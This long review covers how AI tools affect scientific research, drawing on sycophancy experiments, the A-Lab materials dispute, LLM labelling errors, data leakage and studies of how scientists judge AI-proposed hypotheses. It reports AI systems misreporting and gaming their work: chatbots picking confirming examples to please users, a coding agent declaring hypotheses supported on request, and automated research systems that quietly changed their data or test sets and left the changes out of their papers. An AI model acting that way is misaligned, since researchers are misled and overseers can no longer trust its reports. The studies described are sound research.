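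Warned users in the simulation knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but had to work out from the conversation how often it was. They did much better than unwarned users, but when 10% to 50% of the chatbot's responses were sycophantic, they still went wrong more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, they noticed the pattern and discounted what they heard. True but selectively chosen facts misled warned users more than made-up ones did, probably because selection is harder to detect. The simulation doesn't measure how often this happens to real people, since Chandra and colleagues chose the probabilities for illustration.

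### The experiment

In the original number task, in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule by proposing sequences of their own. The rule was any three increasing numbers. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), six participants got it right at the first attempt and 21 eventually did. People mostly proposed sequences that fitted their current guess, which psychologists call a positive test strategy. The task became a standard illustration of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. But Klayman and Ha argued in 1987 that positive testing is often sensible, for instance when what one is looking for is rare. It fails when the guess is a special case of the true rule, because then every positive test succeeds.

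In Batista and Griffiths's version, the AI supplied the sequences. They recruited 557 people through the online platform Prolific and paid them $1.10 for a task that took about five minutes. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The AI was GPT-5.1-Chat, which was given different instructions for each of five groups.

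| What the AI did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed sequences that broke the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% | No figure given |
| Showed sequences that fitted the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ran the task with no instructions about sequences or praise (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

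People who used the default chatbot became slightly more confident and almost never found the rule. With random sequences, five times as many found it, and average confidence fell sharply. That contrast is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, although Batista and Griffiths had not preregistered this comparison.

The other differences in discovery are much less certain. The gap between confirming and disconfirming sequences, a central prediction, was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). Participants using the default chatbot found the rule less often than those given disconfirming sequences, but this difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043), and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Batista and Griffiths describe the default and confirming groups as statistically equivalent in discovery, but they allowed for a difference of up to 11.9 percentage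 points, twice the default group's discovery rate. The results for confidence are firmer. Even among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones.

Praise seems to matter less than the choice of examples. The group that got enthusiastic validation found the rule twice as often as the default group, though the paper reports no direct test of that difference. A researcher may therefore gain little by telling her chatbot to stop complimenting her.

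More participants also dropped out with random sequences, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% with confirming sequences. Confused participants may have quit, which would make the random group look more successful than it was. But even if 16.1% had also left before giving a final hypothesis, and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%.

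The participants were not chosen for being scientists, had no stake in their hypotheses, and could not test sequences of their own. No replication with researchers appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the size of the effect in a laboratory is unknown.

### Do newer models agree less?

GPT-5.1-Chat is several generations old, and how sycophantic its successors are depends on how sycophancy is measured. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) describes the usual methods. Evaluators state an opinion and count how often the model agrees, dispute the model's answers and count how often it changes them, or compare its answers with and without the user's opinion in the prompt.

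Giving way to a user isn't always bad, because the model's first answer may have been wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates regressive sycophancy, where a model drops a correct answer, from progressive sycophancy, where it drops a wrong one. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophancy in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but the model went from right to wrong in only 14.7% of cases. A model may also give way because it was already unsure, so *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures conformity against the model's uncertainty.

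The best models have become much less likely to claim proofs of false mathematical statements. *BrokenMath* (2025) found that GPT-5, the strongest model it tested, produced "proofs" of false statements in 28.5% of cases. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) asks models to try to prove conjectures that recent papers have refuted. In the August edition of this test, GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses and never claimed a proof. It called the statement false in 77 and said in the other 91 that it could not prove it. The two tests use different statements, so the figures don't form an exact trend.

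Other current models do less well. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7% on this test, but Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8% in October, and no model with downloadable weights has beaten 66.7%. Results for other sciences are older. According to the AI evaluation company Arena, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models challenged the premise far more often than other companies' models in BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions in fields including physics and medicine.

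These tests show whether a model will endorse a false statement, but Batista and Griffiths's mechanism doesn't require a model to do so. Every sequence their confirming AI showed was a valid example of the true rule. A model could pass all the mathematical tests and still choose its examples to suit the user. The tests by Dekoninck and colleagues also consist of single requests, whereas a researcher may argue with a chatbot for an hour.

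*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) studied data analysis, which is closer to real research. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each tested 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. When the prompt gave the researcher an anti-immigration view, the agents changed some of their methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts stayed the same. When the prompt explicitly told them to look for supportive findings, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, with essentially the same estimates. It had left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. Reading only the conclusion would have misled a researcher, who could have noticed the problem by reading the estimates.

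Researchers may not choose a less agreeable tool even when one exists. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave 200 online participants different versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy questions with. In separate tests, a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement gave correct answers 81.9% of the time under pressure, compared with 59.6% for the standard version. Participants found the accurate version less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy. They changed their opinions about as often with every version, but were more likely to lose confidence with the accurate version than with the standard one. These were lay people discussing contested opinions, and scientists may value contradiction more when they are checking a result.

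### Illusions of understanding in research communities

An overconfident scientist usually has colleagues who disagree, but Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry about what happens when those colleagues rely on the same AI tools. They start from the fact that people depend on others' knowledge and easily mistake it for their own. In one experiment they cite, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves. Likewise, a scientist whose model predicts her data accurately may wrongly think she can explain the data, which Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of explanatory depth.

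The argument also applies to whole fields. AI makes some kinds of research faster and cheaper, so more scientists do them. They may then believe they are considering all possible hypotheses when they are considering only those AI can test (an illusion of exploratory breadth). They may also treat their tools as neutral, although the tools reflect their developers' choices and the contents of their training data (an illusion of objectivity). This leaves fewer scientists using other methods, who might notice a shared mistake. In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett compares this to planting a single crop, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest.

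Experiments support the claim about individuals, while the claim about communities is a prediction. The experiments were mostly on lay people, and Messeri and Crockett call it an open question whether expertise protects against such illusions.

Less variety in research approaches isn't always harmful, according to simulations in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026). Each simulated community had 100 researchers, who each made 20 yes-or-no choices about how to do their research. An AI advised on ten of the choices by recommending whatever the most successful researcher was doing, which cut the variety of approaches by a quarter on average. When those ten choices had little to do with the other ten, and researchers asked the AI only occasionally, the community still ended up with better strategies than one without AI. When the choices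 depended on each other, the advice was useless or harmful. Communities whose researchers could already explore most of the choices themselves often benefited at first but did worse later. Advice fitted to each researcher's situation helped in a much wider range of conditions, but the simulated AI could identify the best next step for each person, which no real system can be sure of doing.

Alizadeh and colleagues found no loss of variety. Codex tried about as many statistical models per run as human teams working on the same data, and Claude Code tried about three times as many. But everyone in the study had the same question and dataset, so it couldn't test Messeri and Crockett's concern that scientists may also stop asking certain questions.

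*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) makes a different objection, that things can go wrong even when nobody is under an illusion. A journal or funder can accept a polished AI-written interpretation as an achievement while everyone involved knows how the model produced it. If so, teaching scientists about their illusions won't be enough.

### What data, colleagues and replication would correct

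Unlike the participants in the experiment, scientists can run their own tests, and the results don't depend on which hypothesis they favour. In the number example, testing one sequence such as 10-4-28 is enough to overturn odds of 125 to 1, but most experiments are less decisive. Suppose each result favours the true hypothesis 60% of the time and the false one 40%, as in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. To get from 125 to 1 back to even odds, the researcher needs 12 more results against the false hypothesis than for it, which would take about 60 experiments on average.

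Data also help only if the test could have come out differently. Suppose a biologist believes that a drug protects only liver cells, when in fact it protects every kind of cell. All her tests on liver cells succeed, just as 8-10-12 fits both number rules. Having an AI design the tests may not help, because language models can also rely on positive tests. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) analysed 1,200 rule-discovery games and found that a higher share of positive tests strongly predicted failure. If an agreeable AI encourages her to drop a true hypothesis that she doubts, there may be no data to correct her.

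Colleagues are a better safeguard when they start from different ideas. Of the 1,000 researchers in the number example, half end up certain of one rule and half of the other. This sharp disagreement gives them a reason to look for a test that distinguishes the two rules. If they had all started with the narrow rule, because they trained in the same field or got the idea from the same model, they would have no disagreement to prompt that search.

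Replication catches lucky results and faulty procedures, but a second laboratory that repeats the liver-cell experiment will get the same positive result and may take it as confirmation. To find the mistake, someone has to try the drug on a kind of cell that it shouldn't protect if the hypothesis is true.

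## How have wrong AI outputs entered published science?

The best-documented case is a dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its software checked whether new powders matched the lab's target compounds, but did too little to rule out known compounds. As in the liver-cell example, a test could succeed even if the hypothesis was false. By contrast, the evidence on data labelling and automated research systems comes mostly from experiments that show how errors would arise, and seldom from published findings traced to an AI.

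### The A-Lab's new compounds

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured the X-ray diffraction patterns of the products. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which produces a characteristic series of peaks. Two machine-learning models used these patterns to identify the compounds in each sample. Automated Rietveld refinement then checked the result and estimated how much of each compound the sample contained, by adjusting a model crystal until its calculated pattern fit the measured one.

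The A-Lab had no earlier measurements of its targets, so it simulated their diffraction patterns from computed structures. These structures give each element its own positions in the crystal. In real crystals, similar elements such as magnesium and nickel often share positions at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. The ordered and disordered versions can have almost identical diffraction patterns. A measured pattern that fit a predicted compound well could therefore also fit a disordered compound that chemists had known for decades.

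Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised the problem on X soon after the paper appeared. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then contacted him and they began a full analysis. Their group reconstructed the diffraction patterns from the published graphs and fitted them again. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Of the 36 syntheses they classed as claimed full successes, 35 had at least one of these errors:

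- In 24 cases, nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version existed.
- In 18 cases, the fit was too poor to identify the compound.
- In eight cases, the structure used for the fit was not the predicted one.
- In three cases, the compound was correctly identified but already known.

One target was an oxide of magnesium and nickel, Mg3NiO4. The predicted ordered crystal should have produced a peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no peak there. The crystal's repeating unit was also the size expected for a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists had studied for many years. Five other targets were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used in several variants.

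The A-Lab did not check whether each pattern could be explained without a new compound. Leeman and colleagues argue that a chemist who hopes to have made a compound of three elements should first test whether known compounds of those elements, leftover ingredients or contaminants fit the pattern equally well. They criticise the A-Lab's approach as a positive testing strategy, the same habit that misled people in the number task.

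The software misread the patterns, but the team decided what would count as new. They picked targets that the Materials Project, a database of computed crystals, marked as "theoretical", although chemists had already made some of them. When a target fitted badly and the team suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered version instead and still counted the target as made. The claim of novelty then passed the journal's review.

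Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Nature published a correction in 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, explain that "new" was supposed to mean new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. After re-analysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of these and called the other four inconclusive. (These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues counted.)

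The two groups' conclusions differ partly because they classify the same results differently. In the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues count a partially disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues count it as a known compound. They also disagree about the data. Szymanski and colleagues say that each of the 36 patterns fits only if the target is included, while their critics explain many of the patterns with known compounds. But in the correction, Szymanski and colleagues no longer defend the claim that made the paper famous, that an AI-driven laboratory had found dozens of materials new to science.

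The correction has had some effect. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, cites the new count, although the PubMed Central copy of the corrected paper still has a summary line crediting the A-Lab with "41 novel compounds". The laboratory's methods have also changed. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), the A-Lab's samples first go through a search of known crystal structures. The search program, introduced in *Dara* (2025), considers several explanations for each pattern.

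Checking that a compound is new is hard for people as well. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. They counted a prediction as successful only if the ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds clearly met this standard, while ten targets came out disordered. The group had used the databases to screen out known compounds, but a later literature search found that other chemists had already reported three of the compounds it made. One was in the main database of known crystals, although it was labelled theoretical in the Materials Project.

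The same kind of mistake has appeared elsewhere since the A-Lab critique. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that MatterGen, an AI model that generates crystal structures, "predicts compounds from the training dataset". Di Gianluca and colleagues say that one compound it proposed, a disordered oxide of tantalum and chromium, dates from 1971.

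### How labelling errors become findings

Social scientists use language models to label texts, for example by political position or tone, and then look for differences between groups. The harm from labelling errors depends on which texts the models mislabel.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sentences from each of two parties' manifestos and wants to know which party takes more right-wing economic positions. Each party's sample actually contains 300 right-wing sentences. If a model mislabels a random 10% of all sentences, it will count about 340 right-wing sentences for each party, and the researcher will correctly find no difference. But suppose the model misses 10% of the right-wing sentences from both parties, and wrongly labels 5% of the first party's other sentences as right-wing and 15% of the second party's. It will count about 305 right-wing sentences for the first party and 375 for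 the second. This difference is statistically significant but false, even though the model labels about 90% of the sentences correctly.

Random errors can also hide a real difference. If the true counts were 300 and 350, the difference would be significant. With 10% random errors, the model would count about 340 and 380, and the difference would no longer be significant.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, using several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both human labels and the models' labels, treating the result from the human labels as correct. They use "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether intentional or not.

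| Error | GPT-4o (lowest overall risk) | Llama 3.2 1B (highest overall risk) | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds an effect where there is none | 26.3% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
| Misses a real effect | 31.7% | 59.1% | 93.0% |
| Finds a real effect in the wrong direction | 4.3% | 15.7% | 4.3% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31.2% | 50.3% | 52.6% |

The first row covers only hypotheses without a real effect, and the next two rows cover only hypotheses with one. The overall risk weights these two sets equally. Random labels rarely produced a false effect, because random errors tend to fall equally on both groups of texts being compared. GPT-4o produced false effects three times as often, which suggests that its errors followed patterns in the texts.

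Accurate labelling did not guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on F1, a standard measure of labelling performance, and still led to a wrong conclusion half the time. Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable. Detailed prompts and prompts with examples made little difference once Baumann and colleagues accounted for the task, the model and its performance.

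A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70%. The language model produces the wrong labels, but the researcher chooses which set of labels to publish, and readers who see only that set can't tell that it was selected.

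Human-labelled samples can reduce false findings, but they don't eliminate errors. When Baumann and colleagues used 100 human labels and no model labels, false effects fell to about 10%. Adding the models' labels without correction raised the figure to between 30% and 40%. Statistical corrections use the human-labelled sample to estimate how the model errs, then adjust the result. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for this. Two such methods reduced false effects to the intended level, but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Even 1,000 human labels used alone left an overall risk of error of about 20%, because a small sample can miss a real effect. Human labels alone are therefore safer for a researcher who wants to announce a new effect, but they may miss a weak one.

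These rates may overstate the problem in one respect. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, Baumann and colleagues count the second result as an error, even if the two estimates are almost the same. The rates may also understate the problem, because they removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, and ordinary projects have to deal with those. The models they tested were much weaker than current ones. Within each family, larger models made fewer errors, though the gains shrank with size.

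Studies from 2026 still find systematic errors in AI labels. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), some models labelled too leniently, which can make an online platform look safer than it is. Others applied neutral labels too often, which can make public opinion look less polarised. Since the direction of the bias differs between models, switching models halfway through a project could reverse its conclusion. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which examines how labelling errors affect statistical patterns in online conversations, found a bias on every forum it tested. Whether the bias distorted a pattern depended on where in the conversation the errors fell. Neither checking overall agreement with human labels nor correcting for known error rates solved this problem.

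Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 did not address how to validate the model. Social scientists who follow such advice may accept wrong labels without comparing them with human ones. Baumann and colleagues did not identify any particular published finding as false.

### Data leakage

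In the A-Lab and labelling cases, an AI gave wrong answers. Data leakage is instead an error people make when testing a model. Information from the test data gets into the model's training, so the model does better on the test than it would on new cases.

Suppose a hospital has two scans from each of 100 patients, half of whom have a disease. A researcher randomly puts half of the scans into a training set and the other half into a test set. The model learns to recognise individual patients from the shape of their bones, but learns nothing about the disease. About half of the test scans will come from patients whose other scan was in the training set. The model will get all of these right, and half of the rest by guessing. Its accuracy will be about 75% on the test set but 50% on new patients. Putting both scans of each patient into the same set would have revealed the lower figure.

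In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They also investigated a claim in political science that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. They reran the analyses behind four papers that supported the claim and found leakage in all four. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and two later papers reused the filled-in dataset. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

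The models in these papers did what their users had set them up to do. The mistake was human, because neither the researchers nor the reviewers had made sure that the test data were separate from the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan could find the errors because the data and code were available. Nobody could have told from the published accuracy figures alone whether the models had learned to predict wars.

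### What automated research systems leave out of their papers

An automated research system can also change its own test without reporting it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper. The systems had to develop a method for learning a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. To detect leakage, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious.

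Neither system trained on the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 either used only part of the data it was given or generated new data, and in four of those five it reported 97% to 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory made such changes in two of its 20 runs, scoring slightly above the limit in one and below it in the other. Neither of those two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change, and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers didn't either. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs was faster training or prototyping. Changing the data for that reason would be acceptable in a trial run if the paper disclosed it.

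The systems also chose badly when deciding which experiments to report. If a system tries many methods, some will score well on the test data by luck, so it should choose among them using other data and save the test for the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose this experiment in 49% of trials, though it had never chosen it before the reversal. Agent Laboratory chose it in 10%, up from 1%. The developers had let the selection step see the test scores, so the design is partly at fault.

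The AI Scientist v2 also chose easy tests more often when it was shown how well earlier methods had done on each. Nearly half of its choices then came from the easiest of five categories, compared with 18% without that information. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four tests on the list, whatever they were.

Someone reading only the final paper would probably miss these flaws. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to look for them in a set of projects, half of which were flawed. Given only the paper, the model classified 51% of projects correctly, about as well as guessing. Given the logs and code too, it classified 74% correctly, but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had planted some of the flaws and did not test human reviewers.

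Papers from The AI Scientist v2 and similar systems have passed peer review at workshops and at one major conference. Luo and colleagues did not check those papers for the same flaws, so their experiment doesn't show that any published result is wrong. Both systems they tested used models that are now old, and newer models may change their tests less often or describe the changes more openly.

### Fabricated citations

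A language model may invent a plausible-sounding paper and cite it. Unlike a misread diffraction pattern, this error can be found without expertise, by looking up the reference. Yet in January 2026 the AI-detection company GPTZero reported about 100 fabricated citations in roughly 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The language models made the original errors, but neither the researchers who submitted the papers nor the reviewers had looked up the references.

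The NeurIPS organisers pointed out that a false reference doesn't make a paper's results false. It does more harm when the argument depends on it, for example when a paper cites a non-existent experiment to justify assuming that a drug is safe. The NeurIPS count doesn't show how often that happens.

### Has an AI error entrenched a false theory?

None of these cases shows that an AI error has entrenched a false theory, which would require researchers to build on the error and keep believing the theory despite evidence against it. Critics challenged the A-Lab's claims soon after publication. The correction took more than two years, but the claims were about individual compounds and no theory depended on them. The fabricated citations are isolated errors as far as anyone has shown. The studies of labelling and automated research measure risks under test conditions.

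The closest case is civil war prediction, where several papers supported the same mistaken view. Two of them took their error from an earlier one, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. But the view was about which statistical method forecasts better, not about the causes of war. The error also came from how people had prepared the data, so the case is poor evidence of what happens when scientists follow wrong AI advice.

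The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none exists, because people found these errors only by reanalysing the data, rerunning the code or looking up the references. The chemists could recognise the A-Lab's compounds because other chemists had made them before. If a language model's labels hide a real effect, anyone is even less likely to notice the mistake, because researchers who drop a hypothesis seldom publish a result that others could check.

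## Why do scientists reject AI suggestions, and when is the rejection a mistake?

Scientists are less willing to pursue AI hypotheses that they think are unlikely to be true or that differ from their own work. Rejecting a hypothesis is a mistake only if it deserved a test, and laboratories seldom test the hypotheses they reject. Researchers therefore know more about which suggestions scientists reject than about how often they are wrong to do so.

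### Which AI hypotheses scientists would pursue

In the largest survey on this question, Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists with recent preprints to judge AI hypotheses about their own research questions. For each preprint, a model extracted the question and its background, and a filter discarded extracts that gave away the scientists' own hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed answers. Each scientist received five of these, rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to study each one for a new paper. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. About two-thirds of the preprints were in biology and a fifth in medicine, with the rest in social science and chemistry.

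Willingness was more strongly associated with a hypothesis's rated probability than with its rated feasibility or novelty. When Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses rated by the same scientist, each extra point of probability went with 0.31 points more willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Biologists and medical researchers gave probability more weight than social scientists did, perhaps because they lose more when an experiment fails.

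Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with a text-similarity score that usually falls between 0 and 1. When two hypotheses had the same ratings, scientists were about 0.13 points more willing to pursue one that scored 0.1 higher on similarity. They also tended to rate similar hypotheses as more probable and feasible, though less novel, so their overall preference for familiar ideas was larger than this 0.13-point difference.

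More-cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated the hypotheses' quality about the same as other scientists did. The most cited scientists in a field were only 0.16 points less willing than the least cited, about the same difference as taking half a point off a hypothesis's rated probability. The difference came mainly from social science, where it was 0.51 points, compared with roughly 0.06 in biology and 0.12 in medicine. Scientists who had published more research involving AI were no more willing than others.

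### Why a refusal may not be a mistake

Nobody tested the hypotheses in the survey, so we don't know how many of the rejections were correct. If most of the hypotheses were false, the scientists who rejected more of them may have made better decisions. To find out, someone would have to test a random sample of the rejected hypotheses.

A scientist may also decline to write a paper about a hypothesis she believes. If she has five hypotheses and time for one project, she has to turn down four. Highly cited scientists may have less free time or more money tied to existing projects, which would make them less willing to pursue an idea without changing how they rate it.

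Practical limits could also explain the preference for familiar ideas. The survey counted a hypothesis as feasible if someone could measure the variables and test it, even if the respondent's own laboratory could not. A biologist who works on yeast might therefore give a mouse experiment the top feasibility rating but still decline it because her laboratory has no mice.

Respondents also knew that the hypotheses came from an AI, and Bao and colleagues had warned them that some "may be intentionally weak". People can react to the source of advice regardless of its content. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of research on prediction, cites an experiment in which people preferred a human's forecasts to identical ones from a statistical method. Since every respondent knew the source, the survey can't show how much of their reluctance was a reaction to it.

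### What experts think when they don't know the source

In blinded comparisons, experts have rated AI ideas higher than human ones, at least at first. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University ran such a comparison with 104 researchers in natural language processing. Reviewers judged 49 proposals per group, all edited into a similar style (*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, 2026). They gave the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84 (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026). The AI had an advantage because it generated many ideas and an automatic procedure selected among them, while each person contributed only one.

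The reviewers' enthusiasm did not last once the ideas were tested. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from that comparison, which took about 100 hours on average. Reviewers then rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
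|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four ratings. The AI ideas ended up scoring lower, but with only 24 AI and 19 human projects, that final difference could be due to chance. A researcher who had ignored the reviewers' initial preference for the AI ideas would probably have lost little. The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and newer models' ideas may hold up better.

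### What AI suggestions leave out

Another reason for caution is that language models seldom suggest that an effect doesn't exist. Bao and colleagues counted only cases where the researcher expected to find no effect, not the formal null hypothesis that every statistical test has. In one of their examples, social scientists proposed that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not change their hostility towards the opposing party. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would reduce hostility, and another model, o3, predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan people were.

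Authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, while nearly all the models did so in less than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where authors had proposed one, none of the 26 models did. Giving models more background or web access did not close the gap. The most likely cause is that journals publish few null results, so models have few to learn from. Sycophancy is a less convincing explanation, because models not yet trained to follow instructions did not consistently propose more null hypotheses.

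Because of this gap, a scientist can be right to reject a whole list of suggestions. If a drug has no effect on a disease, every hypothesis about how it cures the disease is false, so a scientist who picks the best of five proposed mechanisms will still be wrong.

Asking a second AI is unlikely to settle the matter. The AI judges in the survey rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, and they considered AI hypotheses more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses 7.30 out of 9 for novelty and the authors' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Human judgement is also unreliable. In a separate analysis of 26,731 conference submissions, Bao and colleagues found that reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

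Bao and colleagues also simulated a field that relies heavily on AI. They chose the numbers themselves, so the simulation illustrates what could happen but isn't evidence that it does. Full automation raises the number of studies per question from three to 30, but the studies share more of their errors. The share of null results that are hidden also rises, from 75% to 85%, which makes small effects look larger than they are. The simulation measures "net knowledge" as one minus the average squared error of the field's estimates. Net knowledge is highest at an intermediate level of AI use and falls to 0.56 with full automation, compared with 0.76 if no null results were hidden. Only about a quarter of that loss comes from AI hiding more null results than people do, because the same equations give about 0.61 with the human rate of 75%.

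### Giving one's own opinion too much weight

Experiments in which the right answer is known can show why people reject good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict business students' performance from their application data. Participants then chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of their own predictions or those of a statistical model. The model was more accurate on average in all five experiments, so people who chose their own predictions could expect to earn less.

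One of these experiments shows how self-confidence can lead to this mistake. In a university laboratory, 206 people made 15 practice predictions and saw the model's predictions and the right answers. The experimenters randomly assigned them to one of three bonus schemes. One group had to come within 20 percentile points of the right answer, another had to come within five, and people in the third earned more the smaller their average error was. People with the easy 20-point target were more confident in their own predictions than the others (3.20 against 2.67 on a five-point scale), but about equally confident in the model's. They also bet on the model less often, although the difference from the five-point group alone was borderline. Their higher self-confidence statistically accounted for the effect of the easy target on their bets.

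Most people who were equally confident in the human and the model bet on the human. Participants seemed more willing to use the model when the alternative was another person's predictions rather than their own, but this compares separate experiments.

The participants were not experts in admissions, and a scientist may have better grounds for self-confidence. But Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which expertise in a subject made people rely less on a formula and perform worse. A scientist's preference for hypotheses like her own could have the same cause, although Bao and colleagues' data cannot distinguish this explanation from a lack of time or equipment.

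### Losing confidence after seeing errors

People also abandon an algorithm more readily than a person after seeing both make mistakes, which Dietvorst and colleagues call algorithm aversion. Their first experiment randomly assigned 361 participants to four groups. Before placing their bets, one group saw the results of the model's predictions, another saw the results of its own predictions, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither.

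Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. People who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.49 for those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own results did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves, even though their errors were larger than the model's. Betting on the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves.

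The effect persisted even when the model was far more accurate than the participants. In the largest experiment, 1,036 online participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers. The model's average error was about half of theirs, but people who had seen its results were still less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model outperform the human. Even they chose the model less often than participants who had never seen its results, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments that made this comparison.

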